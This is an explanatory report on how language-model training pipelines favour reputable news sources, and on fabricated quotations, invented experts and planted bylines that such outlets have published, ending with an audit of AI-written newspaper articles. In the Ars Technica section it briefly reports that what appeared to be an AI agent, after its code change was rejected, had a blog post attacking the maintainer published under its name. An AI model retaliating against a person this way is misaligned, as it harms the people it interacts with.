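# Trusted news sources, fabricated content and the curation of language-model training data

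## How training pipelines turn a source's reputation into weight

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini acquire much of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when they learn to make these predictions from a huge text collection. These collections often run to trillions of tokens, mostly from the open web. They are too large for people to read, so developers use rules to select the text. Many of these rules are source-quality heuristics, which judge a document by its origin, or by its similarity to text from approved origins, without checking its claims.

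Established publishers have often benefited from these heuristics, on the reasonable ground that editors catch mistakes before publication. Some of these publishers now carry fabrications, which are quotations, people, events or references that do not exist but are presented as real, such as an invented professor quoted by name. AI tools produced many of them. However, a reporter can draft with a chatbot and get every fact right, and an ordinary error, such as a wrong date, is not a fabrication.

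### From web crawl to training mixture

Most pipelines begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. The later steps vary in order and strictness. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Meituan, give an unusually complete account in *CuraWeb*. They built an English collection of two trillion tokens from twelve years of Common Crawl and counted the documents left after each step.

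Li and colleagues started with 184.9 billion documents. They extracted the main text of each page, dropping headers, footers and advertisements, and used a language classifier to keep the English pages. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion documents, and a blocklist of spam and adult web addresses reduced that to 39.1 billion. They then applied rules based on countable properties, such as the number of words, the ratio of symbols to words or the share of alphabetic characters. They loosened the usual thresholds, because strict ones discard pages full of formulas, and kept 34.2 billion documents rather than the 12.7 billion that the usual ones would have left.

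A quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by their similarity to chosen examples of good text, then cut the collection to 23.2 billion. The examples now often come from a larger model's grades. For CuraWeb, GPT-4o graded 500,000 documents, and a model with 300 million parameters learned to reproduce the grades with less computation. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public dataset, was filtered in a similar way. Llama 3 graded web pages for educational value, a small classifier learned the grades, and a cutoff of 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

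Deduplication removes near-copies, which exact matching misses. The usual method, MinHash, compares compressed fingerprints of the short word sequences in each document. MinHash cut CuraWeb from 23.2 billion documents to just under 8 billion. Comparing the remaining documents by meaning then cut the total to 6.4 billion, about 3.5% of the original crawl.

In the last step, developers set how often the model will train on the text that remains by assigning each dataset, or type of document, a share of the training mixture. The model goes through a dataset several times if its share is large compared with its size, but may never train on most of it if the share is small. Upweighting a source means training on its text more often than its share of the raw collection would give.

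### Where reputation enters

A source's reputation affects training data most plainly when a developer decides that a collection is good and adds all of it. Developers usually add Wikipedia and collections of books this way, and sometimes news. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the model's developers added a news collection called RealNews to their web data. Developers can also hand-pick text for a model that already exists. *Reading the News* (2026) describes continued pretraining, in which an existing model gets further next-token training on new documents, in this case articles from Swedish publications. The filters removed foreign-language articles, roundups of links and, as the largest group, articles that software had generated from templates to report sports results, property sales and weather forecasts. Those template articles are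 machine-written but not false, and none of the filtered categories would cover an interview with an invented person written in ordinary newspaper prose.

A quality classifier extends the privilege to pages that nobody picked. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, trained one to tell approved text from raw Common Crawl. The approved text was Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. A page scored well if its words resembled those of the approved collections. Brown and colleagues kept a document whenever a random draw from a Pareto distribution, with its parameter set to 9, exceeded one minus the document's score. With the function they used, the chance of survival for a document with score *s* works out as

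(2 − *s*)⁻⁹

A document with a perfect score for resemblance to approved text is always kept. The chance of being kept falls to 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at zero, so small differences in resemblance can make large differences in that chance.

Mixture weights then multiply whatever preference the earlier steps have produced. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes source weights together with upsampling to increase the model's exposure to "verified, high-value data". The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Touvron and colleagues (2023) proposed upsampling documents from the most reliable sources to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Developers can weight text by topic and quality rather than by named source. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the open model's developers sorted web text into 24 topics and split each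 topic into 20 tiers by quality score, which gave them 480 bins to weight separately. Because they did not sort by format, a news report and a blog post on the same election land in the same topic, and only the quality score separates them. Developers can also rank domains by how well linked they are, or put a page's web address in front of its text during training.

Some of these methods treat a whole website as reliable, making it a trusted domain, while others judge each page separately. Both kinds decide without first examining what an article claims.

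### The arithmetic of one article

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but Brown and colleagues published its full training mixture, so we can calculate how much being in a favoured dataset increased a document's weight. They trained the model on 300 billion tokens.

| Dataset | Size (billion tokens) | Share of mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
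| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText, contained pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of votes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes this threshold as a rough guide to "whether people found the link interesting or useful". It doesn't directly measure accuracy, though pages that people find interesting or useful may also be more accurate.

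The last column of the table gives exposure, the average number of times that the model saw a document during training. It follows from the other figures:

exposure = (share of mixture × total training tokens) ÷ size of dataset

Exposure for filtered Common Crawl is 0.60 × 300 ÷ 410, or 0.44. Documents were sampled without replacement, so the model saw a given page once or, more likely, not at all. It saw WebText2 pages about three times. The paper reports 2.9 passes for WebText2, but the formula gives 3.5, and rounding alone does not explain the difference. Dividing the more cautious figure, 2.9, by 0.44 gives WebText2 a multiplier of about 6.6 over filtered Common Crawl.

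Suppose a newspaper and an obscure blog each publish an interview with an economist who does not exist. Reddit users link to the newspaper's page, which puts it into WebText2, while the blog's page passes the Common Crawl filter. The newspaper's interview appears in training 2.9 times on average, and the blog's 0.44 times. The formula doesn't depend on an article's content, so the newspaper's fabricated interview gets the same multiplier of 6.6 as an accurate report on the same site would.

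That figure compares the newspaper only with pages that had passed the filter. A raw page with a classifier score of 0.5 had a 2.6% chance of passing, so its expected exposure was about 0.011, before allowing for deduplication. The newspaper's advantage over such a page is roughly 250 to one.

Upweighting can still be a reasonable choice. Brown and colleagues wrote that the repetition "accepts a small amount of overfitting in exchange for higher quality training data", and this exchange may also improve truthfulness. The total length of training is fixed, so every extra pass over a newspaper displaces other text. As long as fabrications are rarer in the newspaper than in the text it displaces, upweighting lowers the fabricated share of the training text. But the newspaper's rate of fabrication can change after developers have chosen it as a source. In a mixture like GPT-3's, each new fabrication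 in the favoured dataset adds as much exposure as six or seven in the filtered crawl.

### Do the weights favour news?

News outlets were prominent in the datasets of GPT-3's generation. OpenAI never released WebText, but other researchers built an open copy, OpenWebText. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues counted its documents by website. The BBC and the Guardian led with 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters, with the Daily Mail ninth. The ten largest domains, nearly all news outlets, supplied about a tenth of the collection.

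Publishers have made larger claims. The News/Media Alliance's *AI White Paper with Technical Analysis* (2023) estimated that publisher content was overweighted by "over 5 to almost 100" times. The range comes from a count of web addresses from 16 publications that the Alliance's members had volunteered. Those addresses made up 0.02% of a Common Crawl snapshot, 0.15% of C4 (Google's filtered version of Common Crawl), 1.8% of OpenWebText and 1.97% of its successor, OpenWebText2.

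Individual publications vary widely around the average. One accounts for two-thirds of the sample's addresses in OpenWebText. Another has a share there about a tenth as large as its share of Common Crawl, so Reddit's users did not favor every member of the Alliance. Even without the dominant publication, the remaining fifteen are overweighted in OpenWebText by a factor of more than thirty, according to the counts in the white paper. The two datasets also cover different periods, since the Common Crawl snapshot dates from the summer of 2021 and OpenWebText ends in 2017. The researchers warned against reading the counts as a measure of what any commercial model had learned from.

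Executives at Ziff Davis, a digital media company, ran a similar study a year later. They found that 15 premium publishers supplied nearly 10% of the addresses in a replica of OpenWebText, according to Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data*. Price (2024), in *AI developers favor premium media content for training*, reports that the publishers' share ranged from 0.44% in Common Crawl to 12.04% in OpenWebText2, about 27 times as high.

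Both studies come from parties with money at stake. The Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 news organisations, supported the research and published it as part of a legal argument that training on its members' work without permission infringes copyright. One of the two authors at Ziff Davis was the company's lead AI attorney. The company had no large licensing deal with an AI firm at the time and has since sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, according to a US court's *Opinion and Order* (2025). Price was writing for Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body. These interests are a reason to check the choice of publishers and the headline ratios, but they don't undermine the basic finding, because Gururangan and colleagues, academics writing on a different question, found a similar concentration of news. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*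 (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides data for further checks, including domain statistics for 96 crawl snapshots and standardised address lists for three training collections.

OpenWebText and its relatives are dated evidence, since they reflect the tastes of Reddit before 2021 and newer pipelines depend far more on classifiers. Classifiers can also favour news. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found that news and explanatory articles had the largest proportion of text that its classifier rated as high quality. But some developers now reduce news content. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model for business use, describes running a topic classifier over public web data and finding that advertising, lifestyle news, and entertainment and sports news made up most of it. The developers reduced "low-value news and advertising content", kept science and technology, and increased finance,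 law, manufacturing and healthcare. They then deleted every text with a quality score below 0.6 out of 1. The news they reduced was probably celebrity and lifestyle coverage, although the report does not specify which news counted as low-value or how much they removed.

CuraWeb gives news no special treatment. A document must pass its classifier filter's tests of writing, coherence, completeness and safety. Li and colleagues found that the filter rejected documents mainly for failures of format (garbled text, broken sentences, too much noise) rather than factual errors. CuraWeb then selects the final sample from the remaining documents using a combined score, 60% for content value (knowledge, education, helpfulness and reasoning) and 40% for diversity. A clean news article has a good chance of being included under these rules, and an invented interview in it doesn't lower that chance.

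Publishers can also opt out, and many news sites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) notes that the effect of leaving out major publishers remains poorly understood. Ziff Davis alleges that OpenAI's crawler ignored its robots.txt instructions, so a site's refusal doesn't prove that its text was left out of the training data.

Outsiders can say little about the leading commercial models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) observes that reports on closed models only occasionally discuss pretraining data, and its examples are GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google DeepMind's Gopher, all several generations old. In 2023 the Alliance's researchers wrote that no outsider knew exactly what the leading models had trained on, and Axios reported in 2024 that AI firms generally do not say what data they use. Repeating the GPT-3 calculation for a current model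 would require its list of sources, their sizes and their weights. Open projects publish some of this information, but the share of news in the frontier models of late 2026 can only be inferred from older and more open systems. Axios also reported that most new deals between publishers and AI companies concern retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question, rather than training. A licensing agreement is therefore weak evidence that a publisher's text carries extra weight in pretraining.

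### What a quality score measures

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's quality filter separates reliable news sources from unreliable ones. They rebuilt the filter from its published description and ran it on 9,900 articles from news sources that a fact-checking site rates as highly factual and 7,700 from sources that it rates as unreliable. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.085). This result does not prove that the scores are identical, and the unreliable group surely contains accurate articles because the ratings apply to whole outlets. With more than 17,000 articles, however, the test should have shown a difference if the filter tracked factual reliability to any useful degree.

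Subject and style did affect the scores. Among opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

Newer classifiers are trained on a language model's grades, and their scores also depend on presentation. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tried, from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu's. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages failed the usual threshold of 3 in their original wording but passed it after rewording. The problem comes partly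 from the language model's grading. On 100 pages, chosen from those whose scores changed most after rewording, human graders using the same criteria gave marks 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. This matters for fabricated news because a language model can write fluent, impersonal, well-organised prose on request, even about people who don't exist.

Developers keep these classifiers because they improve scores on standard tests. Li and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on several collections and compared them on ten such tests; models trained on CuraWeb averaged 48.1%, and those trained on the best rival averaged 46.3%. The reason for such gains is less clear than the name "quality" suggests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filtering improves test results without bringing the data closer to the approved examples, and attributed the benefit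 largely to the removal of bad text. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, gather evidence that classifier scores often diverge from a text's measured usefulness in training, and argue for selecting data by its traced effect on a model's abilities. That would measure usefulness better, but benchmarks of school mathematics or reading comprehension don't penalize a model for learning about an economist who does not exist, so selecting data by its benefit to benchmark scores would not filter out the fabricated interview.

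A few developers do consider accuracy. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, lists "factual reliability and use of credible sources" among the criteria by which a classifier sorted web pages into low, medium and high quality. The classifier learned from labels that a language model had generated, and it reproduced them with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 75%. Because its only input is the page, it can detect that an article names an expert and a university but cannot check whether the university ever employed that person.

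## False quotations and invented people in established news outlets

Developers rely on newsrooms to check that quoted people exist and said the words attributed to them. Since 2023, established outlets have repeatedly published false quotations and featured nonexistent authors and experts. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), which the British journalism trade magazine Press Gazette keeps updated, lists the main cases of AI use going wrong in news.

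Some entries on that list involve no reported fabrication. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, which Crikey's rules forbid. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. Both outlets said they objected to the use of AI. The incidents below involve invented material, and in at least one of them people wrote nearly all of the text.

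### Real people, invented words

In the summer of 2024 CJ Baker, a reporter at the Powell Tribune in Wyoming, became suspicious of stories in a rival paper, the Cody Enterprise. Quotations from the governor and a local prosecutor seemed slightly off, and some sentences sounded robotic. A 26 June story about a parade ended with an explanation of the inverted pyramid, the newswriting convention of putting the most important facts first. Seven of the people quoted told Baker that they had never spoken to the reporter, Aaron Pelczar, according to *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* (Hanson, 2024). Pelczar, who was new to journalism and had worked at the paper for two months, admitted using AI and resigned. By mid-August the Enterprise's own review had found AI-generated quotations attributed to six people in seven stories, and the editor was still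 checking other stories.

Readers could not easily spot the false quotations. The people misquoted told the editor that the words sounded like something they would say. One story's quotation from the governor was entirely made up. Another story apparently mixed invented words with real ones from a news release, so anyone who looked up the real words would have found them. The governor's staff learned of both fabrications only when Baker called.

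A chatbot can produce such quotations without anyone asking it to deceive. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism training and research organisation, told Hanson that a user could give a chatbot a criminal affidavit and ask for a news story with quotes from local officials. The chatbot will supply these quotes even though the affidavit contains none.

Ars Technica, a technology site owned by Condé Nast, published false quotations that came from a paraphrase. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used Python plotting library, rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent. A blog post attacking him then appeared under the agent's name. Ars Technica covered the dispute on 13 February and attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that were not there. Shambaugh updated the blog to say that he had neither spoken to the site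 nor written those words.

Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, took responsibility. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that he had been ill and rushing to finish, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog in place of its words. Edwards also said that he and his co-author had written the article's text themselves. If so, a detector that classifies whole articles would probably have labeled this one human-written. The blog was public, so searching it for the quoted sentences would have exposed the problem in seconds. The Cody quotations could not be checked this way because they supposedly came from private conversations.

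Tobitt reports that The New York Times made a similar mistake in 2026, when it published an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation.

Experience does not prevent this kind of mistake. Peter Vandermeersch, a fellow in journalism and society at the European newspaper group Mediahuis, had been editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and head of Mediahuis's Irish division. In March 2026 Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, contacted the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) about Vandermeersch's write-up of one of its issues. The write-up quoted eight people, but van den Bos could not find the quotations in the issue or anywhere else. One of the eight wrote CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) and could find no record of having said the words. Van den Bos then went through Vandermeersch's newsletter on Substack, a platform on which anyone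 can publish, and found fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts, or 28%.

Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and presented as quotations what should have been paraphrases. CJR rejects part of that explanation, because nobody had made the statements he was supposedly paraphrasing. Mediahuis suspended him. The newsletter also shows a limit of judging text by its web domain, because Vandermeersch's authority came from his career rather than from the platform, which he shared with many unknown writers.

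### Authors and experts who do not exist

At least six outlets, including Wired and Business Insider, published and later retracted articles under the byline "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelance journalist, according to *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist*, an entry in the OECD's incident database. The database's summaries are themselves AI-generated, so the press reports they link to are better evidence. Those reports began on 21 August 2025, and one of them, from the German agency dpa, describes made-up towns and businesses in the articles. It remained unclear who was behind the name.

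Wired discovered the deception through an invoice that did not match the author's name, according to Tobitt. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit outlet, caught another invented columnist in the same way in 2026. In both cases, the writing itself had not raised enough suspicion. Checking invoices only works on contributors who ask for money, and many opinion columnists write unpaid.

Invented authors can also come from outside contractors. In 2023, Sports Illustrated drew criticism for publishing AI-generated product reviews under the names of reporters who did not exist. The magazine said it was ending its contract with the company that had produced them.

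Invented experts are harder for an editor to notice because a real journalist writes the article and the false person appears in only a few lines. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within months. Forbes used Nicolaou's advice on home offices, Vice on wall colours for anxious dogs, Netmums on colours for a baby's nursery, and Tom's Guide on morning sunlight.

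Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, describes Press Gazette's checks on Nicolaou, the supposed therapist. Its analysis suggested that the profile photograph and much of Nicolaou's output were AI-generated. Press Gazette found no therapy practice online, and the social media profiles all led back to Davincified, a shop selling paint-by-numbers kits, which presented Nicolaou as its expert in residence. Nobody replied to requests for proof of identity. These checks cannot strictly prove that no such person exists, and Waugh says only that Press Gazette could not verify whether Nicolaou exists. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed Nicolaou's profile after the details turned out to be false.

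The advice may still have been sound, since morning sunlight could be good for people whoever recommends it. But readers lost their reason to believe it, which was a therapist's training and experience. A language model trained on these articles would learn from several well-known publications that present the same name as a qualified expert, although possibly none of them checked this independently.

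### Articles written to be planted

Pelczar and Edwards were staff journalists under work pressure. Other fabrications come from people who set out to use an outlet's reputation. OpenAI described one such campaign, "Bogus Bylines", in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026). The operators of a group of ChatGPT accounts in Iran had helped to prepare nearly 100 published articles under the names of seven invented journalists, most of them supposedly American.

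Writing in Persian, the operators asked ChatGPT to polish articles in English, assess each draft against a publication's submission guidelines, suggest revisions and write a covering email to the editor. They also created biographies and social media accounts for several of the names. An editor who looked up a contributor would have found earlier articles and matching profiles, all from the same operators.

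*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) traces a column about the cost to Americans of the war with Iran to the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Its supposed author was Ervin B. Hoskins, a freelance writer. The Star received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had sent the paper opinion pieces for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, thought the column suited his readers and, trusting PeaceVoice, did not check the author's identity. PeaceVoice had not checked it either, so the column ran with the Star's reputation behind it but an unverified author. PeaceVoice said that it had not known of the deception and has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

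The Star was a small target, and the larger outlets that published the campaign's articles were mostly outside the mainstream press. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), Middle East Monitor, a London-based site with nearly two million Facebook followers, ran at least 21 of the articles under four of the names. The site said it had removed those identified as AI-generated. Other articles appeared on Daily Kos, an American political site, in a community section that editors do not review before publication. A rule that treats dailykos.com as a single source gives those posts the same standing as staff articles.

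Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Washington Post report, says the campaign's articles appeared in at least 20 American outlets, while i24NEWS and Mina report more than a dozen outlets. The two figures are compatible, but the outlets were not all American, since Middle East Monitor is British.

The attribution to Iran rests mainly on OpenAI, which could see the accounts and their instructions. Some evidence is also available to others. Account information on the Hoskins social media profiles pointed to activity in Iran. *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the Washington Post's reporting, notes that OpenAI's verification tool identified the author photograph in the Star as made with the company's own image software. OpenAI thought a commercial company was probably running the campaign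 for hire. It rated the campaign's impact at four on a scale of six because the operators had placed articles in real outlets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*. The rating does not measure how many readers changed their minds.

Not all of the articles contained false claims. Many argued a nuanced case, and one that criticised an Israeli minister also expressed support for Israel's security. Mina observes that readers could be misled about who was speaking even when the argument was legitimate. A fact-checker checking each claim might find little to correct. The false bylines also matter for a training pipeline, because they make one group's opinions look like those of seven independent writers.

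### A trusted address under a new owner

Space Daily had covered space for more than three decades when Brown Brothers Media bought it. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the site then published large amounts of AI-generated text under the names of invented experts. One, "Dr. Katherine Chen," was supposedly an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who had spent fifteen years designing autonomous spacecraft systems. Another, "Dr. James Whitfield," was supposedly a medical researcher at the European Space Agency.

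The European agency told Futurism, the technology magazine that investigated the site, that it had no record of Whitfield ever working there. NASA declined to comment, and its website did not mention Chen. Stronger evidence came from the site's owner, Brown Brothers Media, which admitted that until May 2026 its publications had used bylines that did not identify real people, some of them with false credentials. The company said it stopped using them that month and began to remove or correct the older articles. After Futurism's inquiries began, it deleted vast numbers of articles and many of the author profiles.

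The publisher itself had invented the experts, so no outsider had to deceive an editor. After the sale, the site kept its web address and the links and reputation it had earned under its former owners. A developer who had approved spacedaily.com before the sale would keep collecting from it unless someone reviewed the list of approved sites. Tangermann estimates that the site was drawing ten million page views a month, so its traffic would not have revealed the change either.

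Removing the whole domain would also discard decades of earlier reporting. A developer could instead approve pages published before the site was sold and examine later ones separately. This requires a record of when websites change hands, which a developer can seldom get from the pages' text. Collections built from many years of crawls, such as CuraWeb, can contain pages from several owners of the same address.

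### What a crawler finds after a retraction

A crawler copies a page as it is at the time of the visit, and the copy stays the same if the publisher later changes the page. A dataset's contents therefore depend on when the crawler visited as well as on the publisher's honesty.

Ars Technica published the article at 2:40pm Eastern time on 13 February and removed it at 4:22pm, according to the retraction notice quoted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026). A crawler that visited during those 102 minutes would have copied the false quotations. A later visit might have found only an error page, as 404 Media did when it checked the link on a later day, although MediaPost dates the retraction notice to the Friday of publication. Once the notice was at that address, a crawler would have copied the notice instead.

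We can estimate the chance of copying the false version if a crawler visits once, at a random moment in the first 30 days:

chance = time the false version stood during those 30 days ÷ 30 days

For Ars Technica this is 102 minutes out of 43,200, or about 0.24%. A crawler that follows news feeds would have a much better chance, because it visits pages soon after they appear. The table applies the same calculation to three other articles, assuming each stayed up unchanged until the problem became public. The publication dates of the Forbes article and the Star column come from their web addresses.

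| Article | Published | Removed or exposed | Interval | Chance of copying the false version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica, report on the AI agent | 13 February 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 102 minutes | 0.24% |
| Port St. Joe Star, Hoskins column | 22 September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 16 days | 53% |
| Cody Enterprise, parade story | 26 June 2024 | 12 August 2024 | 47 days | 100% |
| Forbes, home-office advice | 10 May 2026 | 18 September 2026 | 131 days | 100% |

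Ars Technica responded unusually quickly because the man it misquoted had a blog and saw the article at once. The Forbes article quoted a therapist who does not exist, so there was no real person to notice the quotation and complain.

A prompt retraction can still leave copies elsewhere. News organisations often syndicate articles, letting other sites republish them. The Tom's Guide article on sunlight seems to have also run on Yahoo, since the two web addresses in Waugh's report have nearly identical wording. If Tom's Guide deleted its version, Yahoo's would remain until someone removed it too. Archives also keep copies. Space Daily deleted Katherine Chen's profile, but the Internet Archive still holds the version it saved on 16 April 2026.

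Deduplication does not reliably remove false articles. MinHash deduplication would probably flag the Tom's Guide and Yahoo versions as near-copies and keep one, but not necessarily the one from the site that later issues a correction. It would not match a false article with its retraction notice, because the two share little wording, so a dataset built from several crawls could include both.

A model trained on both an article and the notice of its withdrawal might learn little from the notice. Ars Technica gave the headline in its notice and wrote that the story "did not meet our standards", but explained in a separate editor's note that an AI tool had produced the quotations. On a page in Press Gazette's list, the Guardian says only that it took an article down "for editorial reasons". News coverage can be more informative than these notices. 404 Media printed one of the invented quotations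 and said in the next sentence that it does not appear in Shambaugh's blog.

Syndication also spreads corrections. OECD's list shows the Guardian's headline about the Blanchard retractions on Yahoo and AOL on the same day. But a correction and the false article spread separately, so a filter may keep either without the other.

Developers could fetch every news page again shortly before training and drop those that had vanished or been replaced by notices. This would remove the Ars Technica article even if the first crawl had copied it. It would also discard accurate articles that had disappeared for other reasons, such as a site redesign, and miss any fabrication that nobody had yet discovered.

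### Why the incidents do not give a rate

A list of incidents is not enough to calculate a rate of fabrication, because it includes only some of the false articles and omits the total number of articles examined. Nearly 100 planted articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, or six or seven a month across all the outlets involved, but without those outlets' total output we cannot tell whether that was a large or a trivial share.

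Many of the known cases came to light by luck, so there are also more false articles than have been found. Baker happened to read a competitor's paper closely. Wired received an odd invoice, and the Iranian operators chose a chatbot whose maker, OpenAI, was looking for such campaigns. If they had used a model running on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no instructions to read. Fabricated quotations that sound plausible to the people misquoted, as those in Cody did, are presumably the most likely to go undetected.

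Press attention distorts the picture further, because an invented freelancer in Wired makes news around the world, while the same byline in a local weekly may get no coverage. The OECD's entry on Blanchard lists 21 press reports, in English and Arabic, all about one invented person, so counting reports would greatly exaggerate the number of fabrications. Tobitt selects the main examples and asks readers to send in others. This is sensible for a list meant to help publishers learn, but it leaves out cases nobody thought worth reporting.

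A longer list in 2026 than in 2024 could reflect more fabrication, more people looking for it, or both. The 28% found in Vandermeersch's newsletter applies to one writer, whom van den Bos examined because he already had grounds for suspicion. An estimate for newspapers in general needs a sample of articles chosen without regard to suspicion.

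## An audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspaper websites. The researchers began with a list of 6,175 sites and kept those that they could reach and that had a working news feed. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper. They ran every article through Pangram, a commercial AI detector.

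Pangram divides a text into segments, scores how likely it is that AI wrote each one, and then labels the whole article. It labelled 90.85% of the articles human-written, 5.24% AI-generated and about 3.9% mixed, meaning that only some segments looked machine-written. The AI-generated and mixed articles together number 17,059, or 9.1%. The labels describe who wrote an article, not whether it is true. A mixed label also doesn't specify what the AI did, since a chatbot might have rewritten two of the reporter's paragraphs or written everything but the introduction.

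### Where AI use was common

Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000, against 9.3% at smaller papers. A developer who upweights large papers would therefore collect relatively little AI text. But circulation does not reliably predict the share flagged at any one paper. Across the 750 smaller papers, the average share was 8.5% and the median only 2.9%, so a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the difference. One of the 24 larger papers reached nearly 25%. The circulation figures date mainly from 2019 and cover only 55% of the articles.

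Rates also differed by owner. Pangram flagged more than 15% of the articles from Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% of those from Hearst and from Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post. Advance Publications, whose sites include pennlive.com and cleveland.com, used AI mostly for the weather, and Pangram flagged 81% of its weather reports. Boone used AI more broadly, and Pangram flagged 68% of its science and technology articles and 56% of its lifestyle articles. *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated* (Tobitt, 2025) describes a PennLive weather story that disclosed its use of AI and that staff had reviewed. Pangram could give the same label to a report like this as to an invented interview, though the two have little in common.

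At the national papers, guest writers were a larger source of AI text than staff reporters. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 0.71% of news articles at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, but 4.56% of opinion pieces. Russell and colleagues also ran the detector on 44,803 opinion pieces that the three papers published since August 2022, and the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Regular columnists had rates below 0.5%. Most of the 219 authors with a flagged piece wrote for the papers only occasionally, and politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed.

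The largest gap was between languages, with Pangram flagging 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Newspapers' use of software to translate human-written English reports probably explains little of this gap. Russell and colleagues tested whether translation made the detector mistake human writing for AI writing by having GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into twelve languages. In Spanish, 4 of the 100 articles labelled human-written were flagged after translation, while 32 of the 200 flagged articles lost their flags. Other translation software could behave differently.

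A reporter's past work can also become an unreliable guide to their new work. Russell and colleagues picked ten reporters with several flagged articles, nearly all of them veterans, and gathered 20,132 of their articles from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The flagged share rose from almost nothing to 40% in 2025, and for the heaviest user it was 519 of 576 articles. The researchers chose these ten for their AI use, so they are not typical, but anyone who built a pipeline that trusted their bylines in 2021 would have had no warning of the change. The list of newspapers also included Argonaut, a site whose articles all appeared to be AI-generated and carried the bylines of reporters the researchers could find nothing about.

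Publishers rarely tell readers when they use AI. The researchers found that only 7 of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, disclosed it. Twelve of the newspapers had public rules allowing AI, two had rules against it, and 186 had no public policy. The abstract of the version that Russell and colleagues published in July 2026 still gives the result of an earlier check, which found 5 disclosures in 100 articles. Publishers' notices would reveal only a few percent of AI-written news, so a developer who wants to find it needs a detector.

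### Checking 200 articles by hand

In a revision of the paper, Russell and colleagues fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference (*p* = 2.3 × 10⁻⁹).

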